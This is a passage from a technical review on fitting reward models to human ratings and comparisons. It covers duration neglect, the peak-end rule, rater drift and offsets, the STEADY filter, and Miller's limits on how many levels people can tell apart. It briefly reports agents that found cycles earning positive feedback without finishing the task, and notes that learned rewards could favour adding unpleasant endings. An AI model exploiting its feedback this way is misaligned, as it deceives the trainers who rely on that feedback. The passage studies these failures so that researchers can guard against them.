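Many rating scales have no negative numbers. Yu and colleagues used 0 to 10 because people know such scales from daily life, and because negative values would have pushed participants towards sorting the robot's actions into good and bad. With such a scale, the fitted step rewards are mostly positive, which favours long attempts. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier research on a similar problem with feedback on single actions. Agents that treated this feedback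 as reward to maximise often found cycles of behaviour that repeatedly earned positive feedback without completing the task.

Comparisons do not fix the zero in this way. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring one segment to another depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G(\sigma_1)-\hat G(\sigma_2))}}$$

Without discounting, adding a constant $k$ to every step reward raises the return of a segment with $n$ steps by $kn$. If two segments have the same length, the difference between their returns stays the same, and so does the predicted probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Any zero therefore fits these comparisons equally well, and the researcher has to choose one, for example by shifting the learned rewards until they average zero. That choice can be just as wrong for a task in which attempts vary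 in length, but the researcher makes it deliberately. If the segments have different lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$, the difference changes by $k(n_1-n_2)$, so comparing them provides evidence about the zero.

A program that learns from ratings can predict each rating as $b+\hat G(\sigma)$, where $b$ is an offset that it learns along with the step rewards. The agent later trains on the step rewards alone. If every attempt has four steps, the program cannot distinguish an offset of 2 from an extra half point per step, because both add 2 points to every rating. It can distinguish them if attempts vary in length and teachers give a long attempt credit for each of its steps, but psychological experiments suggest that people often ignore how long an episode lasted.

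### Whether a judgement is a sum

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) uses a series of painful injections to explain the case for measuring overall pain as a sum. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, then overall pain must be the sum of the pain of each injection. Another painful moment can then only make an episode worse.

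In Fredrickson and Kahneman's first experiment, 32 students watched short films without a plot, such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. As soon as each film ended, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one of the two. The pleasant films averaged 37 seconds in the short version and 111 seconds in the long one, but their average ratings were 50 and 53, a difference that could be due to chance. If the students had added up their pleasure, they should have rated the longer films far higher. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this disregard for length *duration neglect*. They suggest that people remember an episode as a few snapshots and average those.

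According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last one. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged someone else's discomfort, as a teacher judges someone else's behaviour. They saw discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that a person had supposedly reported every five minutes during an experience such as loud drilling. The peak and final ratings explained 94% of the variance in the overall judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort.

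A reward model that adds up the values of individual steps can fit such judgements only by giving the last step the wrong value. If people judge a whole series by averaging its peak and its end, they rate the discomfort of 2-5-8 as 8 and that of 2-5-8-4 as 6. The model must therefore count the extra step as −2, as if moderate discomfort were a relief. With a robot arm, the model could learn to reward a light scrape because light scrapes tended to follow hard blows and made the ending look better.

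Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain over less. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. These included 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end and 5 of the other 11. Most students, 17 of the 32, correctly remembered which trial had lasted longer. When the experiment was repeated without moment-by-moment reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial.

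The effect was smaller in a hospital trial reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003). The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal examination or to one in which the tip of the instrument stayed in the rectum for up to three more minutes, which hurts less than the rest of the procedure. Average pain in the final three minutes was 1.7 out of 10 with the extension and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 with the extension and 4.9 without it. These ratings correlated at 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and only 0.10 with duration. The trial thus supports duration neglect more strongly than the idea that the peak and the end decide the judgement.

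*When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000) describes the evidence for complete duration neglect as mixed. In some studies, people judged longer unpleasant noises to be worse. The paper also points out that preferring the longer trial does not prove that people ignore duration. Someone might add up all the discomfort and then add the final change. This gives 15 + 3 = 18 for 2-5-8 and 19 − 4 = 15 for 2-5-8-4, so this person counts every minute and still prefers the longer series. The objection matters for psychology, but the problem for the reward model remains, because this person's judgement is not a plain sum either.

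Ariely and Loewenstein's more useful point for reward learning is that the importance of duration depends on the question. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, a good answer describes how enjoyable a typical day was, and giving a higher rating just because you stayed for two weeks would be misleading. Ariely and Loewenstein expected people to pay more attention to duration when making a decision or comparing episodes directly, and in four parallel experiments these ways of answering did increase attention to duration. Teachers are therefore most likely to leave duration out when they rate one trajectory on its own, since they are neither making a decision nor comparing trajectories directly.

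None of these experiments involved robots, and the findings carry over only in part. If all clips have the same length, a teacher who averages the steps does no harm, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. If the lengths vary, averaging distorts the fit. Suppose a teacher gives an 8 to a clip with four progress steps and an 8 to a clip with eight. Least squares then assigns 1.2 to each step and predicts 4.8 for the shorter clip and 9.6 for the longer one. A researcher who suspects that teachers average can train the model to predict the average step reward instead of the return.

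The peak-end rule could distort ratings even when all clips have the same length, but it can have little effect on very short clips. Yu and colleagues used three-second clips that showed a single action of the robot, so there was hardly a sequence to summarise. The risk is greater when a teacher rates a complete attempt that lasts a minute. In addition, the participants in the psychological experiments mostly judged how pleasant or painful something was, while a teacher judges whether the robot did its task. In many tasks the ending deserves extra weight, and an additive model can give it that weight by assigning a large reward to the final press.

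Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, do without the assumption of independent steps. (Multiple instance learning means learning from labels that apply to a whole group of items, here the steps of a trajectory.) In their model, a step reward also depends on a hidden state $h$, which summarises what has happened so far:

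$$\hat G(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

The program learns the rewards together with the function $\delta$, which updates the hidden state. The loss is still the squared difference between ratings and predicted returns. Early and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. During policy training, the agent also receives this memory as input, because without it the agent could not distinguish the times when a position earns a reward from the times when the same position earns none.

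Early and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In one of them, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has first picked up a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. A model with independent step rewards had a mean squared error of 7.76 on the returns of new trajectories, compared with 0.39 for their best overall design. That design also tolerated labeling errors. On almost every measure, it outperformed the simpler model trained on correct labels until the researchers swapped at least 30% of its own labels between trajectories. But a program computed all the labels, and each task used several thousand of them, which is a lot to ask of a human teacher. None of the tasks simulated the peak-end rule, although the researchers name it as one reason for their approach.

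Their model could represent the rule exactly. For the series 2-5-8-4, the average of the peak so far and the latest value is 2, then 5, 8 and 6. If the hidden state stores the peak and the latest value, the model can assign contributions of 2, 3, 3 and −2 to the four steps, which add up to 6. An agent trained on this model to keep discomfort low would learn to add a mildly unpleasant ending. A model that fit the teacher's ratings better would therefore reproduce the bias more closely.

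Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raised the same problem for doctors, asking whether they should prolong a painful procedure if it causes more pain but the patient will judge the whole less bad. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise reward with or without the bias, but argue that the reward model must include it in either case. Including it is less helpful than it could be, because the fit cannot show which part is bias. They say that a hidden state in the teacher's mind is mathematically equivalent to one in the environment that only the teacher can see, so the ratings alone cannot show whether the teacher misjudged the ending or had a good reason to value it.

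### Whether the agent's record changes the rating

A teacher may also judge an attempt against what they have come to expect of the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest path that avoided certain green cells. After every step, they set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

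The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. Depending on the group, it spent the first two rounds walking through the green cells ("bad"), taking a safe detour ("alright") or taking the best path ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the detour. All participants thus judged the same first step of that round, but with different expectations:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
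|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is fairly direct evidence that expectations can change the sign of feedback as well as its size. But it comes from a single step of one simple task, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

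They propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of +3 if the agent usually takes the worst action, 0 if it usually takes the middle one, and −3 if it usually takes the best one.

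The results fit this only partly. A dog that had always taken the detour did nothing unusual in the third round, so its step should have been rated about 0, but the mean rating was −18.3. Participants may have been annoyed that the dog had not improved, or they may have compared its step with the path they wanted. The second explanation is closer to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which treats feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy.

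MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), an algorithm that uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. They also showed how feedback of this kind can mislead TAMER, which fits a function to the trainer's numbers. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The trainer meant this as approval, but the reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until driving forward had the higher estimate, and the robot drove off.

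Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour whether the trainer's numbers represent rewards, advantages or agreement with a target policy. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

The dog experiment and the robot demonstration used live feedback on single actions, so they do not show how strongly expectations affect ratings of recorded attempts. The effect could be serious in a training loop where the teacher rates new attempts in each round. Suppose the teacher starts from 5 and adds the attempt's worth minus the agent's usual level. Early on, when attempts are usually worth 2, one worth 4 gets a 7. Later, when they are usually worth 7, one worth 6 gets a 4. The better attempt has the lower rating, so even a loss that uses only the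 order of the ratings would train the reward model to score the worse attempt higher.

If teachers subtract the agent's usual level when they rate, the program can correct for this by learning a separate offset for each round, just as it can learn one for the zero of the scale. This works because the usual level is roughly the same for all attempts in a round. The program also needs some overlap between rounds to tell a stricter teacher from worse behaviour, so the teacher can rate a few old attempts again. When all the recordings exist before rating begins, the researcher can show them in random order so that the teacher doesn't see the agent improve.

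## How consistent ratings are and what inconsistency does to the fit

Even a teacher whose ratings form a perfect interval scale will sometimes rate the same attempt differently, and another teacher may rate more strictly on the same scale. Yu and colleagues measured both effects with people who watched a robot arm press a button.

### The same clips rated twice

The researchers recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half rated each clip from 0 to 10, and the other half clicked "good" or "bad". Every worker judged 200 three-second clips from six attempts, three of which succeeded. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. The researchers did not tell the workers about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice it.

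Self-agreement is the share of clips for which a worker gave the same answer both times. The last column below gives the self-agreement expected from someone who chooses among the possible answers at random, with equal probability.

| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same label | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9.1% |
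| 0 to 10 | Within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10 | Within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

Labels were far more consistent than exact ratings, but the difference disappeared when ratings within two points of each other counted as agreement. This tolerance also raises agreement by chance, so the result does not show that ratings and labels are equally reliable. Few people use the whole scale, and a worker who picked numbers at random between 5 and 9 would agree with themselves within two points 76% of the time, about as often as the real workers did. Labels can also agree by chance. A worker who clicked "good" at random for 86% of the clips would also reach 76%. Yu and colleagues did not correct for chance agreement.

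They also measured how well the feedback correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to infer from it, such as the advantage of an action. They found no significant difference between ratings and labels for any of the three. This is better evidence that ratings are usable, but the correlations depend only on the order of the ratings, so they cannot show whether the gaps between ratings were equal.

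Each clip showed a single action, usually a movement of four or five centimetres, so a worker mainly had to see whether the gripper was getting closer to the button. Someone who rates a complete attempt has to weigh many such movements against each other, which could make the ratings less consistent, but also sees whether the arm succeeded, which could make them more consistent. The study cannot show which effect is stronger.

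Most workers' judgments also shifted up or down overall between the two halves. Yu and colleagues counted a shift if a worker's average rating changed by more than 0.5 points, or the share of "good" labels by more than five percentage points. Of the 45 workers who gave ratings, 41 shifted, 25 of them upwards. Of the 45 who gave labels, 33 shifted, 23 of them upwards. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the workers who gave ratings and 15 of those who gave labels. An average of 100 ratings rarely moves by half a point by chance, so the drift in the ratings is real. It is less certain that ratings drift more than labels, because a test can detect a small shift more easily on an eleven-point scale than with two labels.

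Workers differed from each other even more. The researchers compared each worker's answers with those of the 44 others in the same group, and the distributions differed significantly in 84.4% of the comparisons for ratings and 58.1% for labels. Everyone saw the same clips, so these differences come from the workers. Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose how many rating classes to use, and their choices also varied, from 4 to 12.

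### Noise, drift and fixed differences

These results involve three kinds of error, which affect the fit in different ways. If teacher $j$ rates trajectory $\sigma_i$ at time $t$, the rating can be written as

$$y_{ij}=G(\sigma_i)+b_j+d_j(t)+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $G(\sigma_i)$ is the true return, $b_j$ is a fixed offset that makes the teacher strict or lenient, $d_j(t)$ is the drift in the teacher's standard, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that is independent across ratings and averages zero.

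Noise averages out over many ratings, but its variance remains in the MSE. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, even a perfect model has an MSE of 4 on new ratings. If the true returns also have a standard deviation of 2, a useless model that predicts the average for every attempt has an MSE of 8, only twice that of the perfect model. A large network can get below 4 on its training ratings by memorising the noise, so researchers have to measure the MSE on held-out ratings.

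If a teacher rates a set of attempts twice and their standards don't change in between, half the average squared difference between the two ratings of each attempt estimates the variance of the noise, which is the floor on the mean squared error. If the differences between first and second ratings followed a bell curve, the agreement rates in the button study would imply a noise standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points per rating, and thus a floor between about 1.2 and 2.1.

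Drift in the rater's standard does more damage while the agent is improving, because a stricter standard can hide the improvement even though the MSE stays low. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points out that TAMER is vulnerable to this because it fits all the feedback collected so far by squared error and assumes that the feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy.

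Ratings collected during training can change because the teacher changes or because the agent does, and the ratings alone are not enough to separate the two effects. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback over time, and note that the cause could be tiredness or a response to the agent's progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes the second possibility as diminishing returns, meaning that trainers stop praising good behaviour once the agent shows it reliably. Yu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by showing identical clips in both halves, so the robot's behaviour could not have improved between them.

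Showing stored recordings in random order makes drift in a teacher's ratings act much like random noise. If the teacher steadily becomes two points stricter, the drift then adds only about 0.33 to the MSE, and no group of attempts is systematically rated lower.

Fixed differences between teachers cause a bias that more ratings cannot remove. Suppose a strict teacher rates everything two points too low and a lenient teacher rates everything two points too high. If the strict teacher rates an attempt worth 7 and the lenient teacher rates an attempt worth 4, their ratings are 5 and 6. A model trained on the pooled ratings can fit both exactly, with an MSE of zero, and still learn that the worse attempt is better. If the ratings were noisy and each teacher rated the same attempt a hundred times, the averages would settle near 5 and 6, so the model would learn the wrong order more reliably.

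If both teachers rate both attempts, the better attempt gets a 5 and a 9, and the other gets a 2 and a 6. The model then predicts the averages, 7 and 4, which are the true values. Its MSE is now 4 because every rating is two points from the prediction. In this example, the model with the higher MSE is correct.

### One offset per teacher

The program can also learn how strict each teacher is by adding an offset for each of them to the loss:

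$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)}\bigl(y_{ij}-b_j-\hat G(\sigma_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad \sum_j b_j=0$$

The sum runs over all $N$ ratings. The offsets must sum to zero because the program could otherwise add a point to every predicted return and subtract it from every offset. Each offset therefore measures how strict a teacher is compared with the average teacher. If all teachers are too lenient, the predicted returns will be too high.

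Offsets alone do not solve the problem when each teacher has rated a different attempt. Let the strict teacher's offset be $-b$ and the lenient teacher's $+b$. The predicted returns $5+b$ and $6-b$ fit the two ratings perfectly for any $b$. With $b=0$ they are 5 and 6, which ranks the worse attempt higher, and with $b=2$ they are 7 and 4. If the lenient teacher also rates the better attempt and gives it a 9, the two teachers differ by four points on the same attempt, so $b=2$ and the program recovers the right order.

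One shared attempt is enough to estimate the gap between the teachers here only because their ratings contain no noise. If the noise in each rating had a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two teachers' ratings of one attempt would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. With 20 shared attempts, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.6.

Not every pair of teachers has to share attempts. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues studied this model in *Calibration with confidence* (2015) for panels that assess research or grant proposals. Ronald Fisher had introduced the basic method in 1940 for trials of crop treatments. If each assessor is linked to everything they have scored, the least squares solution is unique exactly when these links connect everyone, directly or through others. For example, if one teacher shares an attempt with a second, who shares another with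 a third, the program can compare the first teacher with the third. But errors add up along such a chain, so it is better to have many links.

In a simulation with 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored out of 100, the assessors' offsets varied as much as the true values did. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points. Averaging needed more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points, whereas the model with offsets needed only two or three. Extending that model to give more weight to scores that assessors said they were confident in reduced the error by about another point, but it also gives overconfident assessors more influence.

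The benefit was much less clear with grant proposals. A university panel of 11 assessors had scored 43 proposals, with two assessors for each, and MacKay and colleagues reanalysed a disguised version of the data. The estimated offsets ranged from −20.7 to +14.6 points. Including them changed four of the top ten proposals and roughly halved the sum of squared errors. But the model had to estimate 43 values and 11 offsets from only 86 scores, and extra parameters always improve the fit. A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters slightly favoured plain averages, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

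Because a reward model assigns values to steps, it can sometimes be used to distinguish a teacher's strictness from the quality of the attempts, even when teachers rate no attempts in common. Suppose two teachers rate different attempts, and each sees some with few collisions and some with many. Both sets of ratings show how much a collision lowers the rating, so the program can use this to estimate what each teacher would have given the other's attempts. This works only if the reward model is accurate enough to predict those missing ratings. If one teacher sees only attempts without collisions and the other only attempts with them, the program cannot tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the teachers' strictness or the quality of the attempts.

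If the researcher assigns attempts at random, each teacher sees a similar mix, and the difference between their average ratings estimates the difference between their offsets. This estimate is less precise than one from having both teachers rate the same attempts. If the true returns and the noise both have a standard deviation of 2 and each teacher rates 20 attempts, the standard error is 0.9, compared with 0.6 when both rate the same 20. The assignment has to be random. If one teacher works only in the last week of training, the estimate of that teacher's offset will include part of the agent's progress.

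Some teachers also stretch or compress the scale. One who rates a true 4 as 5 and a true 8 as 7 compresses a difference of four points to two. In *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) gave each reviewer an offset and a scale factor and asked when the scores reveal the true qualities, apart from a common shift and stretch. Without noise, the condition is that the reviewers can be merged into a single group covering all the items by repeatedly joining groups that share at least two items. One shared item is not enough, because a lenient reviewer and one who stretches the scale may agree on it and differ on everything else.

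In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) add such corrections to a neural network as a last layer, with separate parameters for each annotator. For numeric labels, these can be an offset and a scale factor. They train the layer with the rest of the network and remove it afterwards. They warn that if the layer has too many parameters, the output below it may no longer represent a shared estimate of the truth. They start each offset at zero and each scale factor at one, so that the layer initially treats all annotators the same.

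The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each teacher, as Kharyal and colleagues did with 100 ratings per participant and task. This avoids mixing ratings from teachers who rate differently. But each model has to learn from one person's ratings, which can still drift over time.

### Standardising the ratings

A simpler correction needs no change to the loss. The researcher subtracts each teacher's average rating from that teacher's ratings, then divides by the standard deviation of that teacher's ratings. With many randomly assigned attempts per teacher, this removes differences in how strict teachers are and how widely they spread their ratings.

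With few ratings, standardising can remove the differences the model should learn. A teacher who gives 6, 6 and 7 and another who gives 1, 1 and 10 end up with the same standardised ratings, −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. The first may have seen three similar attempts, and the second two failures and a success. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates this form of standardising with three scores per reviewer and compares it with a correction that uses known parameters, for example from previous conferences. For a reward model, ratings from an earlier session could provide such parameters if the teacher still rates in the same way.

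Standardising also does harm when teachers agree perfectly but see attempts of different quality. If one teacher correctly rates three attempts 7, 8 and 9 and another correctly rates three others 2, 3 and 4, standardising makes the 7 and the 2 equal. Similarly, standardising one teacher's ratings separately in each round of training removes the agent's improvement between rounds from the ratings. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

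### The STEADY filter

Yu and colleagues designed a filter for ratings called STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics"). It assumes that a teacher's ratings form two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the teacher likes and one for behaviour the teacher dislikes. It turns each rating into a positive or negative label with a weight:

1. The filter splits the teacher's first 20 ratings at their average. The ratings above it form the positive group and the others the negative group.
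2. For each new rating, it tries both groups and chooses the one that leaves the groups farther apart. It measures this by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values of one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other.
3. It calculates a weight from the rating's position within its group.
4. If the rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the filter reduces the overlap. It moves the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group, unless the new rating is itself one of these extremes.
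5. The learning algorithm receives the weight, with a plus or minus sign, instead of the rating.

Let $m$ be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the averages of the two groups, and let $q$ be the share that lies between the rating and its own group's average. The rating's weight is $1+m+q$ if it lies on the side of its group's average away from the other group, and $1-m+q$ if it lies on the side towards the other group.

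Suppose the positive group averages 8, the negative group averages 3, and $m=0.4$. A rating of 9 with $q=0.2$ has a weight of 1.6, and a rating of 7 with $q=0.1$ has a weight of 0.7. If the filter also puts a rating of 5 with $q=0.3$ in the positive group, its weight is 0.9. The published formula gives the 5 more weight than the 7, although the 5 is closer to the negative group's average, which is odd for a quantity that the researchers call a degree of confidence.

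To test the filter, the team trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They scored the runs with a reward function on which the return could range from −50 to 14. STEADY led to higher average returns than every other way of using human feedback:

| Feedback given to the agent | Advantage of STEADY in average return |
|---|---|
| Good or bad labels | 4.22 |
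| Raw ratings minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Ratings turned into labels at the midpoint of 5 | 4.99 |
| Ratings turned into labels at the average of a window of 20 ratings | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Raw ratings ended up 0.90 below labels, so the additional detail in the ratings only helped after filtering.

The experiment does not show which part of the filter helped. The researchers subtracted 5 from every raw rating, even though some workers' averages were far from 5, while STEADY adapts to each worker. Comparing STEADY with ratings centered on each worker's own average would have shown how much the weights add. The researchers also developed and tested the filter on data from the same button task. Because the groups keep old ratings, the filter will probably respond slowly when a teacher starts rating differently.

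It is also unclear whether STEADY would help a reward model that fits returns by MSE, because such a model sums its predictions and TAMER does not. The filter's output depends on how common a rating is in its group, so equal differences in output may not mean equal differences in value.

### When the scales are arbitrary

The corrections so far assume that teachers' scales differ in some simple way. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each teacher gives a better item a higher score, and allow any other distortion of the scale. In their basic case, two teachers each score a different one of two items, assigned at random, and the task is to say which item is better.

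They prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss in every such case. For example, choosing the attempt with the higher score fails with the strict and lenient teachers. If the strict teacher happens to get the better attempt, it scores 5 and the worse one scores 6. If the lenient teacher gets it, it scores 9 and the worse one scores 2. The lenient teacher's attempt always has the higher score, so this rule is right half the time. Comparing average or median scores can still do no better than chance, however many teachers there are, when each teacher scores only one attempt.

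A rule that includes some randomness does better. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(d)}{2},\qquad\text{for example with } w(d)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two scores. When the scores are 5 and 6, the rule chooses the higher one with probability 0.75 and is therefore right only 25% of the time. When they are 9 and 2, it is right about 94% of the time. The average is 59%. The rule works because the gap is larger when the better attempt also has the more generous teacher, and Wang and Shah prove that it beats a coin toss for every pair of increasing scales.

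This counters the common view that only the order of scores is useful when nobody knows how people use the scale. But if both teachers rated accurately, they would give the attempts 7 and 4, and the rule would choose the better one only 87.5% of the time, whereas taking the higher score would always be right. The rule also needs random assignment, and it produces only an order, while an MSE loss requires values.

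Wang and Shah had peer review and laboratory tests in mind, where people spend considerable time on each judgement. They exclude quick online tasks because a person's scores in them may contradict their own ranking. Rating hundreds of three-second clips is such a task.

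## Why a precise number is hard to give

To give one of the arm's attempts a 7, a teacher has to notice what matters in the clip, such as a knock against the casing, and weigh events spread over time, so that a hesitant start and a clean press become one impression. Then the teacher recalls what good and poor attempts look like, places this one between them and picks a number. The same standard has to serve for the next clip, or the next 7 will mean something else. A comparison changes most of these steps:

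| Step | Rating one clip | Comparing two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One clip | Two clips |
| Weigh events over time | Once | Once per clip |
| Hold in memory | A standard for good and bad | The first clip, while the second plays |
| Judge | Place the clip against the standard | Decide which clip is better |
| Answer | Choose among, say, eleven numbers | Choose a clip or call a tie |
| Keep for the next answer | The standard and the meaning of each number | Only the idea of what counts as better |

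A teacher who compares two clips doesn't have to remember a standard or choose a number, but does have to watch a second clip. If the clips play side by side, the teacher doesn't need to remember the first one but must divide their attention. For about a century, psychologists have studied how people remember standards and assign numbers, mostly with things much simpler than a robot's behaviour.

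### What a comparison cancels out

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He concluded that the impression a single item makes must fluctuate. A sample of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another, and an ambiguous sample fluctuates more. In a comparison, the person picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. The distance between the typical impressions $S_1$ and $S_2$ is then

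$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and $x_{12}$ is the first item's win rate converted to a position on the bell curve. It is 0 if each item wins half the time and 1 if the first wins 84% of the time. The correlation $r$ measures how much the two impressions fluctuate together. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, so the mood has little effect on the choice between them.

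Suppose two attempts differ by one point in true quality and the teacher's impression of each has a standard deviation of one point. If the impressions fluctuate independently, the teacher prefers the better attempt 76% of the time. This rises to 84% if their correlation is $r=0.5$, and to 99% if $r=0.9$. Ratings from different days lack this benefit because the teacher's mood has changed, although two ratings given back to back would have some of it.

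Contrast works in the opposite direction. A very good sample can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which makes $r$ negative. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting or children's drawings, and thought it safe to set $r$ to zero for them. But with $r=0$, comparing two attempts directly orders them no more reliably than judging each one separately and taking the difference. The law therefore explains how comparisons could be steadier than ratings, but it doesn't determine how much steadier they are for a given kind of material.

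### How many levels people can tell apart

Choosing a number adds its own difficulty. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people had to identify items that differed in only one respect. He measured their accuracy in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of $n$ equally likely items without error takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

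In one experiment, listeners heard a tone, answered with a number, and then learned the correct number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose to fourteen, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. Across all the attributes Miller reviewed, from the curvature of a line to the position of a pointer, the average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven levels.

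A scale from 0 to 10 can convey almost 3.5 bits. If the average limit of 2.6 bits also held for judging the quality of an attempt, teachers would often confuse neighbouring numbers. This fits the button study, where workers seldom repeated a rating exactly but usually came close. The scale need not be shorter, because surplus numbers don't necessarily make judgements worse. In another experiment Miller describes, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions that occurred, but both versions gave about 3.25 bits. Even a rating limited to 2.6 bits can carry more than twice as much information as a comparison between two clips.

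Miller's experiments measured accuracy, not effort. The observers could take as long as they wanted, but their accuracy still hit the same low limit. Someone who has to use a fine scale might find it tiring or make a rough guess without much thought.

People can distinguish more items when the items differ in several respects. They could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, or 4.6 bits, which is less than the 6.5 bits that two independent judgements of position would have given. With tones that varied in six ways, listeners reached 7.2 bits, or about 150 distinguishable tones. However, they rated each of the six properties separately, whereas a teacher has to merge speed, collisions and success into one number. An experiment with squares whose size, brightness and hue all changed together may be a closer parallel. Identification rose to 4.1 bits, from an average of 2.7 when only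 one property varied. The teacher similarly has several cues to the same number if the arm's better attempts are also faster and smoother, but has to decide how much weight to give each cue when a fast attempt is also rough.

Miller names three ways around the limit: adding dimensions, making several judgements in a row, and judging items relative to each other. Comparisons use relative judgement, and people may already use it when they rate.

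### Rating against the previous item

Stewart, Brown and Chater argue in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that people do not consult a stable inner scale. They point out that the limit on the information in people's answers hardly rises when the items are farther apart. In their first experiment, 120 students identified tones from sets of six, eight or ten. The answers contained 1.26 bits when neighbouring tones differed by 6% in frequency, and between 1.39 and 1.52 bits when they differed by 12%. Other researchers found that people can tell two tones apart almost perfectly when there are only two, but still confuse the same tones within a larger set. Poor hearing cannot explain this, so the limit must lie in the judgement.

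In their model, people judge how far the current item differs from the previous one and add that difference to the previous correct answer. Traces of earlier differences contaminate the judgement. If $S_n$ is the true level of item $n$, $R_n$ the response and $F_{n-1}$ the correct answer announced for the previous item, a simplified version is

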